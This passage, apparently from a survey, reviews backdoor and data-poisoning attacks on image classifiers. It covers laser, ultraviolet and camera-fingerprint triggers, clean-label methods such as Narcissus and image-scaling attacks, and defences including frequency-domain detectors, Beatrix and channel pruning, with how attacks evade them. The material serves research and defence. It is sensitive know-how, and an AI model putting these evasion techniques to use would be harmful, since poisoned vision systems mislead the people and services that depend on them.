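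*Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* (2023) uses the same effect on systems that nobody has tampered with, to stop them from detecting or matching a face.

Other attacks use visible light that the attacker can switch on and off. In *LaserGuider*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that a flickering lamp has to be very close to its target. They trained models on images with digitally drawn spots, then pointed lasers at traffic signs from a distance. On real photographs, the three kinds of laser spot they tested succeeded 90.5%, 93.2% and 95.3% of the time. The spots are bright, so the attacker turns the laser on just before the camera takes the picture.

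Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FIGhost*, used fluorescent ink, which is transparent until an ultraviolet lamp makes it glow red. Their trigger was a heart on the upper half of a traffic sign, which they chose because it resembles ordinary graffiti. They took 104 photographs with the camera and lamp five metres from the sign, and the attack success rate was at least 94% for every model they tested. The rate fell sharply when the camera was more than 20 metres away. JPEG compression made little difference because the bright red heart remains visible after it.

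The heart is just as visible in the training images, but Yuan and colleagues assume that the attacker runs the training, so no curator sees those images.

### The camera as the trigger

Guo and colleagues left both the scene and the image alone. Their backdoor responds to the phone that took the picture.

In a phone camera, a grid of coloured filters lets each point on the sensor record only red, green or blue. Software estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring points, and the method varies between phones. Sensor defects, white balance and compression leave traces as well. Guo and colleagues call the combined traces the camera's fingerprint.

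They photographed ten kinds of object with ten phones, taking 200 pictures of each kind with each phone. This gave 20,000 images, half for training and half for testing. They also took 150 pictures of other objects with each phone, for a total of 21,500. To plant the backdoor, they chose one phone and changed the labels of its training images to the target class.

An ordinary classifier responds only weakly to such faint traces and may memorise the relabelled images instead. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to recognise the chosen phone. They combined part of this network with edge-enhancing filters to build a special classifier, and implanted the backdoor in it. Because an unusual design might make the victim suspicious, they then trained an ordinary network to imitate the special classifier's internal features. The attack requires control over training.

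Across four ordinary network designs, the attack succeeded on 90.7% to 99.8% of the chosen phone's pictures of the ten familiar kinds of object. It succeeded on 94.9% to 99.9% of that phone's pictures of other things, so the models weren't just recognising the objects. On the other phones' pictures, the models were about as accurate as a clean model.

However, the ten phones were all different models, so the experiment can't show whether the backdoor responds to one particular phone or to every phone of that model. If it responds to every phone of a popular model, many people who know nothing about the backdoor would activate it.

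### When there is no original

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS compare an image with its unaltered original, and so do viewers in a pair test. A photograph of someone wearing a bandana as a trigger has no such original. The attacker could take another picture without the bandana, but the person would have moved and the light might have changed, so the scores would partly measure those differences.

Guo and colleagues call their attack perfectly invisible because it changes no pixels. The poisoned image and the original are the same file, so every score is perfect. But the relabelled photographs of jeans would get the same scores, even though the trigger is plainly visible in them.

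A more useful test would compare groups of photographs instead of pairs. Researchers could mix pictures with and without the trigger, all from the kind of place where the system will operate, and ask people to flag any that seem suspicious. If people flag both kinds equally often, the trigger gives them no useful warning. This test would work for bandanas, stripes and phones, but its results would apply only to that setting. People might learn to recognise one phone's colours without finding its pictures suspicious.

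For light-based triggers, researchers would have to test people at the scene separately from people who see the photographs, because a flickering lamp that looks normal to someone under it produces visible stripes in the picture. With a laser, the result also depends on whether anyone is watching the sign while the laser is on it.

When the trigger is an ordinary object, people can also activate the backdoor by accident, a risk that tests of appearance don't measure. If 2% of a building's 1,000 daily visitors arrive in sunglasses and any sunglasses activate the backdoor, the system will identify about 20 people a day as the same person. Staff would soon notice the errors, even if every photograph looked normal.

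## Labels that give the poison away, and images that keep theirs

A curator who can't see a trigger can still notice a wrong label. Clean-label attacks avoid this by keeping the labels correct, but training then does much less to make the model learn the trigger.

### Ten pictures of airplanes

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment with Poison Ink, Zhang and colleagues relabelled 5,000 randomly chosen images as "airplane". The dataset has 5,000 images in each class, so about 500 of these were airplanes already, and the other 4,500 showed frogs, ships, dogs and so on. The "airplane" class now has about 9,500 images, and 47% of them are visibly wrong. If a curator opens ten at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong label is

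$$1-\left(\frac{5{,}000}{9{,}500}\right)^{10}=0.998$$

This assumes that the curator looks in the right class and can recognise what each small picture shows. It also assumes that the poisoned images replace the originals and that the dataset originally had no wrong labels. A curator who doesn't know which class to suspect and checks ten images from the whole dataset has a 61% chance of finding a wrong label, which rises to 99% with 50 images.

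The result depends heavily on the number of poisoned images:

| Poisoned images | Wrong labels among the "airplanes" | Chance that ten "airplanes" include a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 68 of 5,068 | 13% |
| 500 | 450 of 5,450 | 58% |
| 1,500 | 1,350 of 6,350 | 91% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 of 9,500 | 99.8% |

This is a problem for faint triggers, which tend to need more poisoned images. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) found that about 75 images were enough to teach a CIFAR-10 model a visible black-and-white patch. Poison Ink, whose trigger is much harder to see, failed with 500 images and worked with 1,500, so its wrong labels are much easier to find.

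The curator might notice the poisoning just by counting the images in each class. After the poisoning, "airplane" has 9,500 images and every other class has about 4,500. The imbalance is worse with more classes. Zhang and colleagues' face dataset had about 271 images of each person on average. If they poisoned 10% of it in the same way, almost 14,000 photographs would be labeled as one person, and about 98% of them would show somebody else.

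When few images are poisoned, a curator can find more of them by using a classifier to select images for inspection than by sampling at random. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images by loss. Of those 50,000, 100 were poisoned. A frog labelled "airplane" has a high loss because the classifier assigns that label a low probability. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, whereas a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

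### Why a model ignores a correctly labelled trigger

An attacker can avoid wrong labels by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues tried this with the patch, and it mostly failed. Even when they poisoned a quarter of the target class, or 1,250 images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

The usual loss for a classifier shows why. If the model gives the correct class a probability p, the loss is −log p, and the strength with which this image pushes the class's score upwards during training is

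$$1-p$$

If the model already gives a patched airplane image a 0.99 probability of being an airplane, the cross-entropy gradient on the airplane logit has a magnitude of only 0.01, so the model learns little about the patch. A patched frog labelled "airplane" might start at a probability of 0.01, which gives a gradient of magnitude 0.99. Nothing in the frog suggests an airplane, so the model has to learn the patch to reduce the loss.

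Turner and colleagues therefore made the correctly labelled images harder to recognise before adding the patch. One method used a generative adversarial network, which turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. They found the lists that best reproduced a target image and an image from another class, then generated a new image from a list a fifth of the way from the first to the second. A frog became slightly horse-like but still looked like a frog.

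The other method worked better. It searches for a small change that makes an independently trained classifier as wrong as possible about the image:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\underset{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\le 300}{\arg\max}\;L(f_\theta(x'),\,y)$$

where y is the correct label. An L2 distance of 300 sounds large, but spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it is a typical error of about 5 brightness levels, or a PSNR of about 33 dB. With 75 such images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. Turner and colleagues found the labels plausible in all the images they inspected, but this was their own judgement and not a test with viewers.

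They also checked that the models had learned the patch for the expected reason. When they removed the patch from the poisoned training images, the loss on those images stayed high throughout training. The models relied on the patch because they had not learned to recognise the altered objects.

The 75-image result used a fully visible patch and no random cropping or flipping during training. When training included those common transformations, a patch in one corner hardly worked, so Turner and colleagues put a copy in each corner. They also made the patch fainter by adding or subtracting 16 brightness levels instead of painting it black and white. The attack then needed at least 300 poisoned images, or 6% of the target class.

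### A trigger that the training set never contains

In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019), the patch doesn't appear in the training images at all. Suppose the attacker wants a model to mistake slot machines with a coloured patch for terriers. The attacker starts with a photograph of a terrier, t, and a photograph of a slot machine with the patch, s, and looks for an image z that solves

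$$\min_z\;\lVert f(z)-f(s)\rVert_2^2\quad\text{while}\quad\lVert z-t\rVert_\infty<16$$

Here f stands for the internal features that an existing network computes from an image. The limit keeps every colour value within 16 levels of the terrier photograph, so z still looks like a terrier and has the correct label, but its features are close to those of the patched slot machine. When the victim trains a classifier on these features, learning to label z "terrier" also makes the classifier more likely to label patched slot machines "terrier".

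One such image would work only for one slot machine with the patch in one position. Saha and colleagues therefore made many poisoned images together, repeatedly matching them with new source photographs and new patch positions.

In most tests, the patch covered less than 2% of the picture. The attack success rates were:

| Victim's classifier | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
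| Two ImageNet classes | 100 | 56.3% |
| Two CIFAR-10 classes | 800 | 81.8% |
| 20 ImageNet classes, one class attacked | 400 | 69.3% |
| 20 ImageNet classes, all other classes attacked | 400 | 30.7% |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes, one class attacked | 400 | 36.0% |

The rates for two classes follow from the published accuracy on patched images, since a misclassified image can only go to the other class. For the two ImageNet classes, ordinary dirty-label poisoning with the same number of images did about as well, at 57.6%, so hiding the patch barely weakened the attack in that test.

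The test favoured the attacker, though. The victim kept the existing network and trained only its last layer, so the features stayed as the attacker had found them. When the victim retrained more layers, the attack weakened. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, report that hidden triggers don't work on networks trained from scratch. Their own attack, which does work on such networks, alters the training images so that they push the model's parameters in the same direction as mislabelled images with a visible patch would.

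### Narcissus: a trigger that resembles its class

All of these attackers choose a pattern first and then find a way to make the model associate it with the target class. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, compute a pattern that already looks like the target class to a classifier:

$$\delta^*=\underset{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 16}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{target class}}L(f_{\text{sub}}(x+\delta),\,t)$$

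Here δ is the pattern, t is the target class and f_sub is the attacker's substitute for the victim's model. If the target is "bird", δ is the faint pattern that makes the substitute most confident in classifying pictures of birds as birds. The pattern is the same for every image, so it is not an image-specific trigger. The victim's model learns it easily because it indicates the same class as the label.

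The attacker also needs to know less. Turner and colleagues' methods use images from other classes, but Narcissus needs only examples of the target class and some unrelated pictures. For the attack on CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues trained the substitute on Tiny ImageNet and then briefly on birds. They compared attacks using the same very small numbers of poisoned images:

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Narcissus | Turner and colleagues' attack | Patch with wrong labels |
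|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 of 50,000 | 97.36% | 3.21% | 88.12% |
| PubFig faces | 3 of 12,454 | 99.89% | 0.15% | 0.00% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50 of 100,000 | 85.81% | 1.72% | 0.39% |

On CIFAR-10, only 25 of the 5,000 images labeled "bird" are poisoned. A curator who opens ten of them has about a 5% chance of seeing a poisoned image, and would then have to notice the noise, because the image does show a bird.

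Other researchers have had mixed results with Narcissus. With 0.3% of the training images poisoned, Tajalli and colleagues measured a success rate of 98.9% on CIFAR-10. At the same poisoning rate, the attack succeeded only 33.1% of the time on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 13.6% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They reached 99% on Tiny ImageNet, but with a trigger about three times as strong as the original limit allows. The attack works, but the small numbers of images in Zeng and colleagues' table may not be enough for other datasets.

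### Faint in training, stronger in use

The limit of 16 levels applies to Narcissus's training images. When attacking the finished model, Zeng and colleagues multiply the pattern by three, so a value can change by up to 48 levels. These limits nearly determine the PSNRs that Tajalli and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, 24.2 dB in training and 14.9 dB in use:

$$20\log_{10}\frac{255}{16}=24.0\text{ dB}\qquad 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{48}=14.5\text{ dB}$$

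These are the lowest values possible under each limit, and they occur when every colour value changes by the maximum. The measured values are only slightly higher, so the trigger changes colour values by nearly the maximum throughout the picture. The SSIM also falls, from 0.818 in training to 0.532 in use.

Most clean-label attacks use a stronger trigger at the later stage. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, the largest permitted changes were:

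| Attack | In training images | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, correct labels | 255 | 255 |
| Blended pattern, correct labels | 51 | 51 |
| Turner and colleagues' attack | 16 | 255 |
| Hidden triggers | 16 | 255 |
| Sleeper Agent | 16 | 255 |
| Narcissus | 16 | 48 |

Zeng and colleagues say that even their magnified trigger is smaller than the others, which is true of its largest single change but not of its L2 distance. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured an L2 distance of 9.98 for Narcissus in use and 2.84 for a BadNets patch.

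An attack can succeed much more often if the attacker uses a stronger trigger on the trained model than in the training images. Turner and colleagues found that whenever their faint patch succeeded more than 20% of the time, showing the full black-and-white version raised the success rate to almost 100%. Saha and colleagues consider ease of use more important than invisibility once the model is trained, since an attacker can stick a patch on an object but can't easily adjust every pixel.

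Zeng and colleagues argue that inputs to a finished model get less scrutiny than training images because the answer often has to come immediately, as in a self-driving car. Their argument is reasonable for a car, but not for a moderator who reviews uploads or a company that stores its inputs and investigates errors. In those cases, the relevant figure is 14.9 dB. Poison Ink has no such gap between training and use, because the attacker uses the same network and ink for both.

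### One picture for the curator, another for the model

Training images are often larger than the model's input, so software shrinks them first. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, exploited this step to hide a trigger from anyone who looks at the original file.

Simple scaling methods use only some of the original pixels. To reduce a picture from 256 by 256 pixels to 32 by 32, the software turns each block of 64 pixels into one. The common bilinear method, without additional smoothing, calculates the new pixel from at most four neighbouring ones and ignores the other 60. Suppose every pixel in a block has a brightness of 100. If someone changes those four pixels to 0, the new pixel is black, but the block's average brightness falls only to about 94. In the full-size picture, the change looks like a small dark dot in a grey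 area.

The attacker looks for the smallest change Δ to the large picture S that makes its reduced version almost identical to a chosen small picture T:

$$\min_\Delta\;\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2\quad\text{while}\quad\lVert\text{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\rVert_\infty\le 1$$

Quiring and Rieck tested this on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels. The chosen small pictures contained a black square in the lower-left corner. With 5% of the training set poisoned, the attack almost always succeeded, and hiding the square made no difference to the success rate. A measure such as PSNR would give very different results before and after scaling, because only the small picture contains the full square.

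They judged the hidden square hard to spot in a quick check, although it left some unusual noise in the corner. But this backdoor was dirty-label, so a curator could catch the images by their incorrect labels.

Quiring and Rieck also tested a clean-label version, which isn't a backdoor because it has no reusable trigger. The attacker picks one test image, such as a photograph of a dog, and blends it at 30% strength into many correctly labelled pictures of cats. Scaling hides the dog from the curator but not from the model, which learns to classify that one photograph as a cat. Quiring and Rieck couldn't see the change even when they looked closely, because it was spread across the whole picture as faint noise.

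The attacker has to know both the scaling method and the model's input size. An insider could plausibly know both, but a stranger is less likely to. The curator can also simply look at the images after scaling, when the black square is visible. An automatic check that shrinks each image, enlarges it again and compares it with the original was less reliable. It caught 94.5% of the blended images with a 1% false-alarm rate but missed the small squares, and Quiring and Rieck found a way to make the blended images harder to detect too.

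### Poison added while the image is made

InvLBA, the attack in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, targets developers who have few photographs and use an image generator to make more. A curator who reviews these synthetic images has no original photographs to ask for.

The generator is Stable Diffusion, which converts a photograph into a compact set of numbers called a latent representation, adds random noise, and removes the noise in steps to produce a new variation. At an intermediate step, InvLBA changes the latent representation z:

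$$z'=(1+w)\,z+b$$

The attacker learns w and b in advance, choosing values that make a substitute classifier assign the resulting pictures to the target class. A limit keeps z′ close to z. Every poisoned image uses the same w and b, but the generator's several remaining noise-removal steps help blend the change into the picture. The attacker makes only some of the target class's synthetic images this way, and all of them keep their correct labels.

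InvLBA's tests used small datasets. Three of them had 100 photographs per class, and the generator added four variations of each photograph. With 20% of the target class poisoned, or about 100 of 500 images in these three datasets, the attack success rate was 98.27% for CIFAR-10 pictures and 72.44% for ImageNet photographs. It was 39.91% for a dataset with 196 kinds of car, and the average over six datasets was 71.74%.

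Earlier clean-label attacks did badly in the same tests. The average success rate of COMBAT, which adds a learned pattern to the pixels, fell from 22.70% on photographs to 7.86% when the training set included synthetic images. Narcissus averaged only 25.31% without synthetic images, though its trigger was limited to 8 levels in training and 16 in use.

The InvLBA paper attributes the drop to how well a clean model still recognises a target image after the attacker adds the trigger. If the image is still easy to recognise, a model trained on it is less likely to learn the trigger, as Turner and colleagues also argued. On ImageNet, the clean model's average confidence in the correct class was 0.33 with older triggers on real photographs, 0.45 with those triggers on synthetic images, and 0.38 with InvLBA. For pictures of pets, confidence barely changed between real and synthetic images, from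 0.29 to 0.30, yet COMBAT's success rate fell from 18.08% to 4.40%. The explanation may be partly right, but something else must have contributed.

The attacker also has to control image generation, for example by running it as a service. A developer who runs an untampered generator is not exposed to this attack.

### Does anyone look?

People mostly don't check the images in the largest datasets by hand. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) says this is infeasible for collections of billions of items from the internet. At one second per image, one person would need about 139 years of eight-hour working days to check a billion images. Souri and colleagues also say that the curation of training data is increasingly automated.

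Some remaining checks don't require anyone to look at the pictures. For collections that copy websites at set times, the 2023 paper proposes waiting before copying, so that the sites' trusted moderators can undo malicious edits first. Its researchers also changed the most popular download program to check for altered files. At the time, they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

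A curator can also check a random sample of a large dataset. If 47% of a class is mislabeled, ten images are enough to notice the problem, whether the class has 9,500 images or 9 million. But if only one image in 10,000 is poisoned, the curator needs a sample of about 30,000 for a 95% chance of including a poisoned one.

The usual reply is that people do review small, medical and purchased datasets, which is plausible and certainly feasible. One person could check the 8,144 photographs in the car dataset from the InvLBA tests in about 11 hours, at five seconds each. Abbasi and colleagues still consider checking and cleaning training data a basic defence. But the case for clean-label attacks depends on what a curator would notice if they looked, and Turner, Saha and Zeng and their colleagues give no figures on how often companies or hospitals check their data.

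Poison Ink therefore has a fairly narrow advantage in the training set. A visible patch works just as well with fewer poisoned images if nobody looks at them, and Poison Ink doesn't help once somebody checks the labels. Invisibility matters most when a curator looks at the images but can't judge the labels, as with strangers' faces or medical scans that only a specialist can read. Even then, the attacker would have to keep the target class from growing suspiciously large.

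## Traces that people miss and software finds

Defenders can use software to look for poison in the fine detail of an image, the features that a model computes from it, or the model's own parameters. A trigger that nobody can see may leave a measurable trace in any of these. Attackers have learned to shrink particular traces, but an attack that leaves a small trace in one place often leaves a large one in another.

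### Images as sums of waves

The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels. JPEG compression uses the same transform. For a row of eight pixels, the strength of pattern k is

$$X_k=c_k\sum_{n=0}^{7}x_n\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi(2n+1)k}{16}\right)$$

where xₙ is the brightness of pixel n, c₀ is about 0.35 and the other constants are 0.5. Pattern 0 measures the overall brightness, and pattern 7 is the finest. For a whole image, the program transforms the rows and then the columns. The reverse transform recovers the original pixels exactly.

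In a smooth gradient with brightness values of 100, 110, 120 and so on up to 170, pattern 1 has a strength of about 64 and pattern 7 about 0.5, ignoring signs. Changing the fifth pixel from 140 to 255 raises the strength of pattern 7 to about 56.

In most of a typical photograph, brightness changes gradually, as in the gradient, rather than abruptly, as at the bright pixel. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) note in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* that the strength of patterns in natural images falls roughly with the square of their frequency, so a pattern ten times finer is about a hundredth as strong. An addition that would be hard to detect among the coarse patterns can therefore stand out among the fine ones.

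All eight kinds of trigger examined had strong fine patterns. A patch has sharp borders. Blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels differ more than usual, and faint noise consists mostly of fine patterns. Networks that generate images leave traces when they enlarge a small internal picture to full size.

Zeng and colleagues, two of whom later worked on Narcissus, then trained a detector without showing it any of these triggers. They took clean images and made altered copies with random blocks, noise, shadows or blended pictures. The detector learned to tell the two kinds apart from their DCTs. For comparison, they trained another detector on the pixels. These are some of the shares of triggered images that each one caught:

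| Trigger | CIFAR-10, DCT | CIFAR-10, pixels | Traffic signs, DCT | Traffic signs, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets square | 90.50% | 1.38% | 92.55% | 17.42% |
| Blended Hello Kitty | 96.30% | 30.90% | 99.43% | 69.91% |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 99.99% | 56.46% | 100% | 84.65% |
| Noise limited to a few pixels | 100% | 0.00% | 99.94% | 16.57% |

Across all triggers and three datasets, the DCT detector caught 98.50% of poisoned images. Half of the test images were clean, so the false alarm rate can be calculated from the published accuracies. It was about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on traffic signs. At a 2% rate, the detector would wrongly flag roughly 1,000 clean images in a training set of 50,000 with 500 poisoned ones, few enough that a defender could discard every flagged image and lose little.

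The result depends on the defender having similar clean images. When Zeng and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 detector on traffic signs, it still caught at least 96% of triggered images but wrongly flagged about 63% of clean ones. Further training with 100 clean signs and 100 altered copies reduced false alarms to about 17% for most triggers, but detection of the blended cartoon fell to 45.67%. The altered copies also resembled the attacks, with random blocks similar to patches and random blends similar to the blended cartoon, so the high scores are weaker evidence that the detector would catch triggers of a completely different design.

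### Triggers made for the transform

An attacker who knows about this detector can leave out the fine patterns, but just blurring an existing trigger doesn't work well. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, blurred triggers succeeded 75.54% of the time on average, and clean accuracy fell from 85.50% to 76.29%. They did better by computing a trigger that pushes a model towards the target class and smoothing it at every step. With 10% of the training images poisoned, this trigger succeeded 97.25% of the time, and clean accuracy was 84.54%.

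The defender can respond by retraining the detector on images with the smooth trigger. After the researchers did this, the detector classified clean and triggered images with 82.49% accuracy and caught 89.37% of images with other blurred triggers it had not been trained on. With the detector in place, the smooth trigger's success rate was 19.72%. Retraining on blurred patches had helped much less, because the detector then recognised only the patch used in training.

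FTrojan uses the wave patterns as the trigger. In the first version of the paper, *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021), the attack converts the image to one brightness channel and two colour channels, because people are less sensitive to changes in colour. It then divides the colour channels into 32 by 32 pixel blocks, applies the DCT, adds a fixed amount to one medium pattern and one fine pattern, and converts everything back.

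The change spreads over the whole block. With the scaling in the formula above, adding 30 to one pattern changes a typical pixel in that colour channel by 30/32, or just under one level. On CIFAR-10, the finished images had a PSNR of 40.9 dB, which means a typical error of about 2.3 levels.

Wang and colleagues (not the group behind BppAttack) point out that FTrojan produces a fixed set of pixel changes, which an attacker can add to any image without repeating the transform. Its trigger is therefore not image-specific.

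With 5% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded between 99.25% and 99.97% of the time on five datasets, though the paper reports an average of 98.78%, which is lower than all five results. To try to find the poisoned images, the researchers then ranked the training images by how unusual their wave patterns were. Only 5% to 6% of the top-ranked images were poisoned, about the same as in a random selection.

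*A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023), by contrast, describes FTrojan's trigger as visible in the frequency domain. Both findings could be right, because natural detail can mask the trigger in a single image, but most of that detail cancels out in an average over thousands of poisoned images, while the constant trigger remains. A defender who compares the average patterns of each class might therefore find a trigger that a search for unusual single images misses.

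Removing fine detail also works better than Wang and colleagues suggest. They filtered the images before training and concluded that every filter lowered accuracy too much. A simple blur did lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 17 points. But the mildest setting of BM3D, a standard method for removing noise from photographs, reduced the attack success rate to 15.84% while lowering clean accuracy only from 87.12% to 82.34%, a loss some defenders would accept.

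Later designs try to avoid traces in both the pixels and the wave patterns of an image. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) warns that careless changes to wave patterns leave recognisable artefacts, and its search for a trigger penalises visible changes in both. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) selects patterns for its attack according to the model's sensitivity to them, and proposes two defences that alter an image's wave patterns before the model classifies it.

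### Clusters in a model's features

Defenders can also look at how the model represents the images. A classifier reduces each image to a list of features, 512 numbers in a standard ResNet18, before its final layer assigns a class. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to pictures of frogs and labels them "airplane". The model learns to label them as airplanes, but their features can form a separate group from those of real airplanes, because the final layer can assign both groups to one class.

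In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) plotted these features while a CIFAR-10 model learned the BadNets patch. The poisoned images soon formed their own cluster, which later split into smaller ones. The researchers think it split because the model had learned both the patch and what each picture shows.

Simple clustering methods detect triggered images less well when every image has its own trigger. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, argue that the average features of clean and triggered images are then too similar to separate. They also found that about 60% of the features did not follow a bell curve, although several earlier detectors had assumed that they would.

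Their detector, Beatrix, looks at which features occur together. A convolutional network produces many channels, each a small map of where the image contains some pattern. Beatrix multiplies the maps of two channels position by position and adds up the results:

$$G_{ij}=\sum_k a_{ik}\,a_{jk}$$

Here aᵢₖ is the value of channel i at position k, and the full table of results is the Gram matrix. Suppose one channel has the values 2, 0, 2, 0. If another channel has the same values, the sum is 8. If it has 0, 2, 0, 2 instead, the sum is 0. Every channel in this example averages 1, so a detector that compares only averages can't distinguish the two cases.

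Beatrix learns the normal range of these sums for each class from a small set of clean images. It then compares a new image's sums with the range for the class the model chose. A frog image containing the trigger and classified as an airplane may have combinations that are rare in real airplane images.

Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix on ISSBA and on Nguyen and Tran's earlier attack, which generates a new pattern for each input. They report an F1 score of 91.1% for Beatrix on backdoors whose triggers vary between images, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. An F1 score is high only if a detector catches most triggered images and raises few false alarms. The 91.1% isn't for ISSBA alone, but ISSBA clearly has to evade detectors that do more than search for one repeated pattern.

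Beatrix needs access to the model's internal features as well as clean images, so a customer who can only send pictures to an online service and read the answers cannot use it.

### A few sensitive channels

A backdoor can also show up in the model's parameters. Training may produce a few channels that respond strongly to the trigger and push the prediction towards the target class. One measure of a channel's sensitivity is its Lipschitz bound, an upper limit on how much its output can change for a given change in its input. If the bound is 6, changing the input by one unit changes the output by at most 6.

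A defence called channel Lipschitzness-based pruning (CLP) calculates this bound for every channel and removes channels with unusually high values. It uses only the model's parameters, so the defender needs no images. Tajalli and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that many attacks with hidden triggers or well-mixed features still fail against it.

Their own measurements show that such a method is more likely to catch DFBA, which edits a finished model and uses a single channel per layer, than BadNets. In CIFAR-10 models, the highest bound was 6.09 in a clean network, 17.8 after DFBA and 6.59 with BadNets. The BadNets value was only 8% above the clean network's, a smaller difference than the roughly 17% by which the bounds varied when the researchers retrained backdoored models with different random seeds.

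Attackers can also train models to evade this measure. Grond, a clean-label attack, penalises or replaces overly sensitive channels during training. Its highest bound on CIFAR-10 was 3.60, lower than the clean model's.

### Ten attacks, three kinds of footprint

In October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues tested whether all these measures reflect one general property, which would let researchers choose whichever was easiest. They used ten attacks and four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette. On each dataset, they ran nine of the attacks at two poisoning rates and DFBA only once, since it needs no poisoned images. This produced 76 backdoored ResNet18 models.

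For each model, they calculated ten scores for the change to the images, three for the separation of clean and triggered images in the features, and three for the concentration of the backdoor in the parameters. They then checked whether the scores ranked the attacks in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The averages were:

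| Scores compared | Correlation within each dataset | All datasets together | 95% interval, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image with image | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Feature with feature | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Parameter with parameter | 0.50 | 0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Image with feature | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Image with parameter | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
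| Feature with parameter | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

The image scores broadly agree with one another, but you can learn almost nothing about the features from them. Their negative correlation with the parameter scores suggests that attacks that change the image less leave larger traces in the parameters. But the interval for that correlation includes zero, so there may be no such trade-off.

The intervals are wide because there are only ten attacks. Eight models with the same attack share a trigger and a design, so Tajalli and colleagues resampled whole attacks instead of treating every model as independent. Some of the agreement between similar scores is automatic. For example, PSNR is calculated from the mean squared error, so the two always produce the same ranking. When the researchers left out three such derived scores, the average correlation was still 0.35 higher within a group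 of scores than between groups, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.52.

They also ranked the models on each dataset and averaged the positions for each attack. Here 0 is the smallest footprint and 1 the largest:

| Attack | Images | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blended pattern | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | **0.15** | 0.67 | 0.70 |
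| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | **0.23** | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | **0.19** |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

No attack had the smallest footprint in images, features and parameters alike. BppAttack, whose images viewers could not tell from clean ones, ranked best for images but was among the worst for parameters. Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend weaken the link between the trigger and the target class so that the features of poisoned images mix with those of clean ones. This reduced their footprint in the features, but they changed the images more than most other attacks did. Grond came closest to a small footprint in all three, but it requires control over training.

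These positions only compare the ten attacks with one another, so they don't show whether a defender would find a given attack. Every score except the channel bound requires something that a defender often lacks, such as the trigger or a list of the poisoned images.

The study didn't include Poison Ink, so no one has used these methods to measure the traces it leaves in the features and parameters. The study also had no human viewers, so the "image" column reflects only similarity scores. The BadNets patch scores better than average in that column, although viewers in other tests nearly always spotted it.

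### Failed attacks can look well hidden

A model that hasn't learned the trigger treats a triggered image much like a clean one. Its features hardly move and no channel reacts strongly, so the backdoor appears to leave almost no trace. Tajalli and colleagues' results for BppAttack on Imagenette show the effect:

| Measure | 5% poisoned | 0.3% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 73.6% | 1.02% |
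| Distance between clean and triggered images in the features | 1.34 | 0.040 |
| Strongest channel response to the trigger | 59.2 | 0.394 |

By the last two rows alone, the version with fewer poisoned images looks far better hidden. It is simply an attack that didn't work.

The comparison included 76 models, of which 15 had an attack success rate below 60% and 25 were below 80%. Adap-Patch, the best attack by the feature scores, reached 60% in only two of its eight models. When the researchers repeated the ranking without the failed attacks, the best attack in each column stayed the same. However, the 80% limit left only one model for Adap-Patch and one for Grond.

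They therefore retrained each of those two models 14 times with different random seeds and target classes. All 15 Grond models and 13 of the 15 Adap-Patch models reached 80%. They compared these with 28 models containing BadNets, a blended pattern, WaNet or BppAttack. Every Adap-Patch model had a smaller footprint than the other attacks on two of the three feature scores, and every Grond model did on two of the three parameter scores. Each design overlapped with the other attacks on its third score. So the two designs reduce the footprints they target, but not by every measure.

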